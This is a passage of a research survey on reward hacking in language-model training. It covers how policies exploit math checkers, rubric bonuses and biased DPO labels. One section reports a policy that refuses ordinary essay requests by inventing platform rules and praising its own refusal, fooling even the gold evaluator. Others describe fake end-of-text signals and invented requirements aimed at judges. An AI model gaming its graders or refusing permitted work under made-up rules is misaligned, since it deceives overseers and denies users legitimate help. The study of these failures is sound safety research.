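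In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the error type with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the propensity. That type also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

A second comparison tests how well each measure separates exploited from unexploited types across the 24 core runs. The usual statistic is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited case scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the measure does no better than chance.

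| Measure taken before training | AUROC, core runs | Ranked the first exploit top, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | cannot rank types |

The false-positive rate scores well on AUROC, probably because many of the 336 cases are easy. For example, one judge accepted each of the 14 types on at most 0.4% of problems, so a low rate correctly rules all of them out. The false-positive rate is worse at predicting which of several accepted types the policy will exploit first, and the gap between 12 and 6 is more informative for that question.

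The 12 successes are not fully independent because these runs began from only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues added six runs with new starting policies. The fine-tuning examples for each included only two types of degenerate answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair of types so that exposure would disagree with one of the two factors. The table shows one run from each of the three settings.

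| Two competing types | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | exploited at step 60 |
| Promise of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | not exploited |
| Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | exploited at step 40 |
| Opening words only | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | exploited later, at step 50 |
| Promise of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | exploited at step 60 |
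| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | not exploited |

The type with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The judge accepted the other type more often in four of those runs, and the policy wrote the other type more often in two.

### How long exploitation takes to appear

Higher exposure also brought exploitation sooner. Across the 12 first exploits, a straight line fitted to the logarithms gives

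$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\,\log(\text{exposure}),$$

where $t$ is the step at which exploitation begins. The slope is close to −1, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. An exposure of 2 corresponds to about step 138 and an exposure of 4 to about step 68.

One would expect this if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses to take hold, since exposure is the rate at which it first collects them. In the main runs, each exploited type had collected 234 to 804 rewarded responses by the time it met the criterion. The number isn't constant, and the rate rises as training reinforces the exploit, but the approximation predicted new runs fairly well. In all nine further runs where exposure correctly predicted the exploit, the onset fell inside the 90% window recorded beforehand. In the six two-type runs, it came earlier than the centre of the window, at 0.62 to 0.73 times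 the predicted step. An estimate based on the growth law, the logarithm of the starting rarity divided by the acceptance advantage, tracked the timing slightly less closely than exposure did.

No type with an exposure below 1.92 met the criterion in the main runs, partly because the runs stopped at 300 steps. By the fitted line, an exposure of 1 would lead to exploitation at about step 280, and the scatter around the line would put many such cases after step 300. If the line held far outside the data, an exposure of 0.03 would need more than 10,000 steps. So although the three control runs showed no exploitation, this does not mean that the original policy would be safe in a much longer run, or in one with many more samples per step.

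Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the same checker without any planted examples. Lyu and colleagues' own unaltered policy wrote only five degenerate answers in 300 steps of training against that checker. A judge that one policy learns to exploit can thus be harmless for another, at least for a while.

### Why exploits spread on hard problems

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The core runs included 12 pairs of runs that shared a judge and a starting policy but differed in problem difficulty. In 7 of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in the other 5 it did not exploit the judge at all. Exposure on easy problems reached 9.4, well above the level that was enough for exploitation on hard ones.

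The GRPO advantage accounts for much of this. Suppose that the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight responses, with scores of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean score is $q$ and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$, so each accepted response has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem, where it was often the only success in its group. It would still count a little over twice as much without the division by the standard deviation, which some versions of GRPO omit.

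The formula covers accepted responses, but a policy also loses when the judge rejects the exploit. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of an exploit is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

which is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the policy's average response. On easy problems that average was above 60%. A trick that worked 60% of the time was no better there than trying to solve the problem. Multiplying propensity by this expected advantage raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because it correctly gave low scores to types with high exposure on easy problems.

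The hard and easy problems also came from different sources. Lyu and colleagues did not train on hard and easy sets from a single source, but they did check that acceptance rates differed by a similar amount within one source. The result is a concern in practice because developers often select difficult problems for reinforcement learning, since the policy has most to learn from them.

### What happens after a patch, or after the first exploit

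A developer who finds an exploit can tell the checker to reject it. Lyu and colleagues imitated this by repeating four runs, each with a rule that rejected one type of answer, after recording a new prediction for each. In two runs, the rule rejected the type with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had originally exploited a different type, and it did so again. In the other two, the rule rejected the type that the policy had first exploited, and the policy exploited something else after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

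Exposure predicted the new first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure predicted the wrong exploit, the judge accepted 30% of outputs of the predicted type and 26% of ordinary outputs, so the policy gained almost nothing by producing the predicted type.

Even a correct prediction identifies only the first exploit. In six runs a second exploit appeared later, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so repeating it brings little advantage. A type that the judge accepts more often can then spread if the policy still produces it. In one two-type run, this happened 130 steps after the first exploit. Three of the second exploits started with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, lower than the starting exposure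 of any first exploit.

These experiments were limited to one small policy, problems with whole-number answers and runs of 300 steps. The detectors recognised only 14 known types of exploit, so they would have missed any others. In most runs about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were degenerate, far more than one would expect in ordinary data. The test of whether higher doses led to more exploitation was inconclusive (p = 0.056), although exploitation occurred in all three runs with planted examples and in none of the three matching controls. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that, when a policy already writes several known exploits occasionally, one can predict which it will exploit first and roughly when.

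### Rubrics and the features they reward

Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Judge errors are then harder to isolate, because several may act at once. To address this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added an error of their own in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a kind closing phrase, praise for the response itself and a rigid three-part layout.

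Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one about following instructions and one about health, which gave eight combinations of feature and prompt set. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, even though every feature earned the same bonus. It did not exploit the bonus in the other two, which they attribute to the rarity of those features on those prompts. This agrees with the role of propensity in the mathematics experiments.

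For the six successful combinations, they measured how strongly the feature was associated with good responses over the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. On the health prompts, the ratio was 1.02 for kindly closings, which the policy exploited from step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which it exploited from step 460. Features with higher ratios were also exploited sooner on the instruction prompts, where the ratio was 1.09 for certain words (step 116), 0.86 for the rigid layout (step 301) and 0.53 for self-praise (step 478).

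One explanation is that a feature common in good responses spreads along with them before the bonus has much effect, while the bonus for a feature common in poor responses must first outweigh their lower scores. Six cases are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that the features differed in how often the policy wrote them at the start. The order was the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

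Policies may be slow to master an exploit after finding it. When asked directly for each feature, the policy produced the rigid layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The layout was also the only exploit that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

The exploits harmed performance. On a health benchmark, the original policy scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

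*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions without planting errors in the judges. With weak judges, much of the apparent improvement disappeared when a panel of stronger models from other families applied the same rubrics. Training with stronger judges reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Part of what remained came from the rubrics themselves. Policies covered more of the points a rubric listed, but their answers became less accurate, less concise and worse overall in evaluations without a rubric.

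*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the rubric-based judge preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things a response should include, so a longer answer with more statements could gain many points and lose few. Some safety items gave credit for a standard recommendation to see a doctor, which the policy could add to any response.

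A judge may apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still overrate a response if the rubric omits accuracy or brevity. A more capable judge that follows the same rubric will have the same problem. The panel that checked the judges also consisted of language models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

### A deceptive pattern that also fooled the gold evaluator

In the experiments so far, a gold evaluator or a second type of test revealed the exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the gold evaluator also gave the exploit high scores.

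Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, as their gold evaluator. It scored about 164,000 existing responses from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first. The reasoning judges were trained by distillation, imitating the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had produced for each score, and then by reinforcement learning. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges on new prompts, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The gold evaluator scored the policies on 1,000 other prompts.

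Training against judges that did not reason had the familiar result that the judges' scores for the policy climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge nor penalties for departing from the reference model, tried at four strengths, prevented the fall.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose together and ended high, which met the study's own criterion for success. But Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had stopped helping users. In their main example, a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refuses an ordinary request for an essay. It claims that the platform's rules forbid the task, marks the response as finished, and adds an assessment that calls the refusal correct. It then invents a rule that prohibits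 exactly what the user asked for. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepts this rule as genuine, and it gives the refusal 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout 100 outputs they inspected by hand.

The deception transferred to a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the time on the creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% of the time on the harder technical prompts. The policies trained from the other two models did not do as well.

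In another experiment, the judge compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The Llama policy trained against this judge won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on technical prompts. Its responses contained false end-of-text signals, repeated self-praise, and extra requirements presented as part of the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the competing response for not meeting them.

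The best evidence for when the main pattern emerged is indirect. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Their published example of the pattern comes from step 1,100. They don't plot how often it occurred during training, so it may have been present at a low rate long before gold scores began to rise quickly. A run of 300 steps would have ended before that faster rise.

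It is also uncertain whether the judges' training data contained the pattern. The responses in that data came from an existing collection of answers that a range of language models had written to ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues left out the examples with responses from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and they do not report searching the rest for the pattern. Such a collection very probably contains refusals and some remarks about the quality of an answer, but it is much less likely to contain a refusal backed by an invented rule and a self-assessment.

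Early experiments had produced outputs designed to manipulate the judge, so the grading instructions included a general warning to check for such outputs and give them very poor scores. Liu and colleagues later rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions to describe this particular pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, exposed policies that exploited non-reasoning judges, but it failed to expose those that exploited reasoning judges. A further experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first having them imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges scored high with the judge and low with the gold evaluator, as did policies trained against non-reasoning judges. Imitation therefore probably made the smaller judges susceptible to the same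 arguments as the gold evaluator, so outputs that earned high scores from the judge during training also earned them from the evaluator afterwards. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, and it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also susceptible.

### Why accuracy tests did not predict exploitation

Developers usually choose a judge by measuring how often it agrees with trusted labels on a fixed set of responses. In these experiments, agreement had little relation to what happened in training. Liu and colleagues report each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

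| Judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Result of training a policy against it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | gold score fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | gold score rose, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | gold score fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | gold score fell |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | gold score rose, through deception |
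| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | gold score fell |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but the policies trained against them behaved quite differently. The judge with the highest agreement overall is in the group where the gold score collapsed.

The mathematics experiments gave similar results. Lyu and colleagues found that accuracy had an AUROC of 0.379, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more. They compared only four judges, too few to conclude that accuracy is harmful. xVerify, the most accurate of the four at 98.5% on ordinary answers, was also the only one that no policy exploited. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker scored 97.9%, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems.

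A judge's test set contains the kinds of responses that models usually write, so errors on rare responses barely affect the judge's average accuracy. During training, the policy moves towards whatever the judge overrates, and those rare responses can become most of what the judge scores. The test set then measures accuracy on responses that the policy no longer produces.

A test of known tricks is more informative, but it also misses some errors. xVerify did well in such a test, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that it also resisted exploitation in training. They suggest that checkers like xVerify are harder to fool because they give a verdict without writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could steer. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave a score directly were exploited as thoroughly as the others. The task may explain the difference, since comparing an answer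 with a reference leaves less room for persuasion than judging an essay.

Using a larger model as the judge only partly protects against these errors. Huang and colleagues found that a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the degenerate answers they tested on average, while a model of the same size specialised for mathematics accepted 12%. Lyu and colleagues tested a newer judge with 35 billion parameters that rejected nearly every type of degenerate answer but accepted a single brace on 85% of problems, a failure that an average over 14 types would have mostly hidden.

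### Does reinforcement learning only reweight existing behaviour?

One could object that reinforcement learning only makes some of a model's existing behaviours more common, so a developer who has studied the starting model already knows what training could bring out. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly reweights outputs that the base model already samples.

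The claim is literally true of any language model, since none gives any text zero probability. It helps a developer predict what training will do only if the behaviours that training amplifies are common enough to appear in a practical number of samples taken beforehand.

The mathematics experiments support it in that form. Measurements of the starting policy predicted the first exploit, and no exploit emerged without planted examples. But the design favoured this outcome, because Lyu and colleagues had made the exploits common before training and looked only for those types. They would not have counted an exploit that the policy assembled gradually from several parts. The later takeovers also show that an exploit's initial frequency does not determine whether it dominates at the end.

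The deceptive refusals are harder to fit into this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B could already refuse a request or comment on its own answer before training. It is unusual that the trained model combined these with a false rule written to match each request, and that it did so throughout the outputs Liu and colleagues inspected. They did not measure how often the model did this before training.

The late rise in gold scores could come from a rare behaviour that grows steadily from the start or from one that the policy assembles part by part, so the rise alone does not show which occurred. The run was also large enough for a simple search to find a rare behaviour. With at least 1,024 responses per step, the policy generated more than 700,000 in the first 700 steps, enough to include about seven examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

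If the pattern already appeared once in 100,000 responses before training, the objection is correct and training only reweighted it. But a developer would probably have missed it. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples to measure propensity on each set of problems, and that many samples would have about a 4% chance of containing even one example. For practical purposes, a behaviour that goes from that rate to nearly all responses is new. To find out whether the policy amplified the whole pattern or assembled it from parts, one would have to take many samples from the starting model, look for the pattern and each of its parts, and see how the judge scores the incomplete versions.

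## What a fixed set of labelled pairs passes on from the judge

In all these training runs, the judge scored the policy's new responses. In offline DPO, the judge's errors can affect the policy only through the recorded labels.

### Two judges with the same labels

Suppose two judges, A and B, prefer the same response in every pair of a dataset but disagree about other responses. For example, judge A accepts an invented rule as a reason to refuse and judge B does not, but no pair contains a refusal that cites one. The judge affects the DPO loss only by choosing which response in each pair is $y_w$, so both judges give the same loss function. If two training runs, one on each judge's labels, also share their starting parameters, settings and random seed, they take the same gradient steps and produce the same final policy.

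The policy trained on A's labels may still write refusals with invented rules, because DPO also changes the probability of responses outside the pairs. But the policy trained on B's labels writes them just as often, so the cause cannot be A's weakness, which offline training could exploit only if it showed in the labels.

The difference between offline and online training comes from which responses are judged, and has little to do with the number of verdicts. A typical dataset of 60,000 pairs records 60,000 verdicts, and the online runs of Lyu and colleagues used 76,800.

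The argument assumes that the judge only labels the fixed pairs. Developers often train several policies with different settings and keep one. If judge A chooses which to keep, it has scored new responses, and the developer has in effect run best-of-n sampling over whole policies. Classical RLHF breaks the assumption in another way, because the reward model fitted to the labels scores new responses during training. Training can then find the reward model's errors, which the labellers may not share.

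Labels also don't record how strongly a judge prefers the winner. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that two reward models can rank all responses the same way and still lead to different policies in KL-penalised training, because their scores differ in scale. Doubling every score changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving $\beta$. If each reward model instead labels a fixed set of pairs by picking the response with the higher score, the labels are identical, and DPO produces the same policy from both.

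### When the judge also picks the pairs

In many recipes, the judge's scores also determine which responses are paired. A model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a pair. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) built pairs this way from five responses per prompt. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used four.

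The two judges must now agree on much more to produce the same policy. They have to pick the same best and worst responses from every group, or their datasets will contain different pairs.

Suppose that 1% of responses have some feature and that the judge always prefers a response with it to one without. If the developer pairs responses at random, exactly one of the two has the feature in about 2% of pairs. If the developer instead pairs the judge's best and worst of five responses to each prompt, the preferred response has the feature whenever any of the five does, which happens for 4.9% of prompts, and the rejected one almost never has it. With 60,000 prompts, the number of pairs that show this preference rises from about 1,200 to 2,900.

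This is best-of-n sampling, carried out once while the developer builds the dataset. It can find errors in the judge that nobody knew about. Among 300,000 candidates, a kind of response with a one in 100,000 chance appears about three times, and a judge that overrates it will put it into the data as a preferred response. But all the candidates come from one fixed model, so an exploit that training would have to build in stages stays as rare as it is in that model.

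### From a slight preference to a large shift

An error that does show in the labels can have a large effect. Suppose that a judge, given two answers of equal quality, prefers the one with formatting 60% of the time. Let $d$ be the formatted answer's implicit reward minus the plain answer's. The average DPO loss over such pairs is

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\,\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, or $d = \log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities, so the log-odds of the formatted answer must rise by $d/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are multiplied by

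$$1.5^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

The table applies the same calculation to other preferences, for a reference model that formats 10% of its answers.

| How often the judge prefers the formatted answer | Factor on the odds at β = 0.1 | Formatted answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 51% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 60% | 58 | 86% |
| 70% | about 4,800 | 99.8% |

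An online run against a reward model that scores formatted answers 0.41 higher has the same optimum as offline training on these labels, for the same $\beta$. Offline training limits which of the judge's errors can affect the policy, but it does not reduce the effect of those that do. If the judge prefers the formatted answer every time, the loss keeps falling as the policy's odds of giving that answer rise, without ever reaching a minimum, so the odds rise until training ends.

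Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, derive the same factor for a bias that all annotators share, and test DPO on a bias of known size. They took response pairs from UltraFeedback and ended every response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards one kind of name. An annotator with that bias picks the response with the favoured name 73% of the time when the two responses are equally good. The policy signed with both kinds of name equally often before DPO, and with the favoured kind with probability 0.96 afterwards.

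The biased annotators did not choose the pairs in this experiment, so the shift came from the labels alone. Odds of 24 to 1 are also far below the formula's optimum, which is about 22,000 to 1 for a log-odds bias of 1.0 with $\beta = 0.1$. Real runs usually stop long before the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of a shift better than its size.

### What a feature needs to get through

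A judge's taste for a feature can affect the labels only if the feature differs within pairs and is correlated with winning. In the model that Ferrara and colleagues use, the annotator's bias is multiplied by 1 if only the first response has the feature, by −1 if only the second has it, and by 0 if both or neither do. If every response in a dataset contains bold text, the labels therefore contain no information about the judge's liking for bold. If the feature varies within pairs but the response that has it wins only half the time, $d$ is zero and the feature gives no reason to change the policy.

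Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure both conditions together. They ask how often one could guess the preferred response by looking only at the feature, tossing a coin when both responses have it or neither does. If a share $s_w$ of preferred responses and a share $s_l$ of rejected ones have the feature, the accuracy of this guess is

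$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(s_w - s_l).$$

Zhang and colleagues counted formats in several existing datasets, and their counts give the following accuracies.

| Dataset and labeller | Bold text, preferred / rejected | Accuracy from bold | Lists, preferred / rejected | Accuracy from lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 63.0% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 55.9% |
| LMSYS-Arena, people | 7.6% / 4.5% | 51.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 53.6% |
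| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 with detailed criteria | 3.2% / 2.6% | 50.3% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 53.3% |

Neither these figures nor the labels themselves can separate a liking for lists from a tendency for better answers to contain them. Ferrara and colleagues prove that lowering every annotator's bias towards a feature by some amount, while raising the feature's true value by the same amount, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The labels therefore cannot determine how much a feature should count, and someone has to decide that on other grounds.

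A feature that predicts the preferred answer with only about 50% accuracy can still be harmful. It may be rare, but if the answer with the feature is preferred every time the two answers differ in it, no pair contradicts the pattern. The feature may also be favoured on some kinds of prompt and disfavoured on others. Suppose that headings appear in 70% of preferred and 30% of rejected answers to mathematics questions, and that these percentages are reversed for an equal number of requests for advice. Headings then predict preference with 50% accuracy overall, but with 70% accuracy within each group if the prediction is reversed for advice. Curci and colleagues point out that a model can distinguish the kinds of prompt and learn a separate shortcut for each.

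A dataset can pass on such features even if no judge reads the responses. Curci and colleagues studied a method that always labels a larger model's response as preferred and a smaller model's as rejected. Any consistent difference between the two models' responses then predicts the label throughout the dataset, and collecting more pairs does not weaken that correlation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on data built this way from several pairs of models, and its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 percentage points. Training on the original data, which had responses from many models and labels from a language-model judge, raised the average by 4.8 points. Curci and colleagues attribute the gap largely to stylistic shortcuts.

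### What a few hundred biased pairs can do

Zhang and colleagues tested how few pairs it takes to make a reward model favour a format. They removed every example with the format from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained further reward models on the same data plus a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs per format, whose responses also differed only in the format.

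| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The changes at 0.70% are much too large to be due to chance, although with 200 test pairs, differences of a few points could be. The unfiltered dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. Across the whole dataset, bold text predicts the label with only 50.35% accuracy. It has such a strong influence because the filtered data contained no other bold text, so there were no pairs in which the bold response was rejected. The result also bears on DPO, since both methods fit the Bradley–Terry model to fixed pairs.

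Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model trained with both kinds of biased pairs for best-of-$n$ sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already formatted much of its output. As $n$ rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, since most sets of 256 candidates must have included both formatted and plain responses. The reward model evidently gave more weight to other differences between them.

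For training, they chose a policy that rarely used bold. Offline DPO used pairs from 60,000 prompts, all labelled before training. Iterative DPO used the same number of prompts and reward-model queries, but in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new responses from the updated policy each time. They also ran PPO. The last column of the table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor.

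| | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12. If the starting policy used bold equally rarely on the training prompts, at most 1.8% of the groups of five included a response with bold text, so at most 1.8% of the preferred responses contained it. The trained policy used bold more than twice as often as that. The policy learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, so it can use a feature much more often than it appears in the preferred ones.

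Iterative DPO reached a bold rate six times that of offline DPO. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, it already used both formats about as often as offline DPO did after training on all the prompts. Adding more pairs from the original policy therefore had little effect, whereas training on pairs from an updated policy greatly increased the formatting.

However, repeated labelling was not the only difference between the methods compared. Iterative DPO also replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty no longer held the policy near its starting point. PPO began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Both online policies also improved more on the benchmark, which suggests they had changed more in general. A high bold rate can also occur without a planted bias. When earlier researchers trained the same starting policy by iterative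 DPO with an ordinary reward model, it used bold in 41.5% of responses.

### Labels from ordinary reward models

Shinoda and colleagues used three existing reward models, with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and did not deliberately add any bias. Each model scored the same five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each reward model, they then trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO to prefer the highest-scored response to each prompt over the lowest-scored one. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the preferred response had more of the feature, excluding ties. The second is the change in the trained policy's average for that feature on a separate set of questions.

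| Reward model | Length | Bold markers | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 54.9%, +16% | 65.3%, +43% | 67.6%, +19% |
| FsfairX, 7B | 63.2%, +22% | 67.1%, +26% | 52.0%, −43% |
| INF, 70B | 50.8%, +26% | 66.8%, +33% | 65.0%, −7% |

Paragraph breaks also increased in all three cases, from 7.8 per response to between 7.85 and 8.6. The policy generally acquired more of what the labels favoured, but the size of each change did not closely match the strength of the preference. Length grew most with the 70-billion-parameter model's labels, although the longer response won only 50.8% of the time in those labels. The same labels favoured exclamation marks, but these became slightly less common after training.

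A count of wins leaves out how much the responses differ in length, so a few very long winners can outweigh many slightly shorter ones. Features also occur together, so a policy that learns to add bold headings and explanations will write longer answers even if the labels do not reward length itself. The extra length could also come from how DPO treats responses outside the pairs. Shinoda and colleagues did not separate these three explanations.

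They did test changing only the judge, by subtracting a penalty for length from the 2-billion-parameter model's scores. The longer response then won 25.7% of the time. The policy trained on the new pairs wrote answers 10% shorter than before DPO, instead of 16% longer. Both runs used the same candidate responses, so the difference came from the judge's scores, which determined both the choice of pairs and their labels. As a side effect of the penalty, the policy used 0.66 exclamation marks per response, compared with 0.50 after training on the unpenalised labels and 0.42 before any DPO.

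The policies also improved by the usual measure, with Gemma's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 48.4% to between 55.3% and 59.0%. Some of that gain may reflect formatting. The benchmark's judge is GPT-4 Turbo, and when Zhang and colleagues gave it pairs that differed only in bold text, it preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half.

### When the policy's own habits shape the pairs

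Developers often build the pairs from responses by the policy they are about to train. The policy's tendencies then determine which features can differ within pairs and which accompany good answers. Hahm and colleagues showed that this can make an unwanted feature more common even when the judge favours responses without it.

Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the phrase "can you". The good answers were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject, while the poor ones were harmful and never mentioned it. The fine-tuned model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%.

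When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of responses with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the keyword itself. Among the cases where GPT-4.1 ranked a response with the keyword first and one without it last, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same order in 99.8%. Human annotators showed the same pattern. By the two-judges argument, replacing a judge changes the result only if the new judge labels some pairs differently, so another judge would not have helped much here.

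The labels were therefore mostly right about which response was better, but they could not show that the keyword had nothing to do with it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general rule for best-of-n sampling and KL-penalised training, which is that a behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among the starting policy's high-scoring responses. When the penalty is strong, the share $p$ of responses with a feature changes by approximately

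$$\frac{1}{\beta}\;p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the bars denote average scores. If the keyword itself costs half a point, but answers that contain it are otherwise two points better, the difference is +1.5 and the keyword spreads.

Hahm and colleagues compared three ways of using these preferences. Before training, 19.4% of the policy's responses to a general set of prompts contained the keyword. DPO on the pairs and PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs both raised this to 100%. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the source dataset contain "can you", so the keyword had spread far beyond the prompts that originally triggered it. Best-of-n sampling with the reward model raised the rate from 20% to 60% at $n = 16$. Response quality rose along with the keyword's frequency in all three cases.

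Further experiments varied how strongly the keyword correlated with quality. Best-of-16 sampling raised the keyword's rate from 11.0% to 33.2% even when responses containing it were only slightly better, but did not raise it when responses with and without it were about equally good. Four independent reward models all preferred responses without the keyword when the content was similar. Best-of-n sampling with these models still made the keyword more common because the policy's better answers contained it, so an accurate judge does not prevent this kind of spread.

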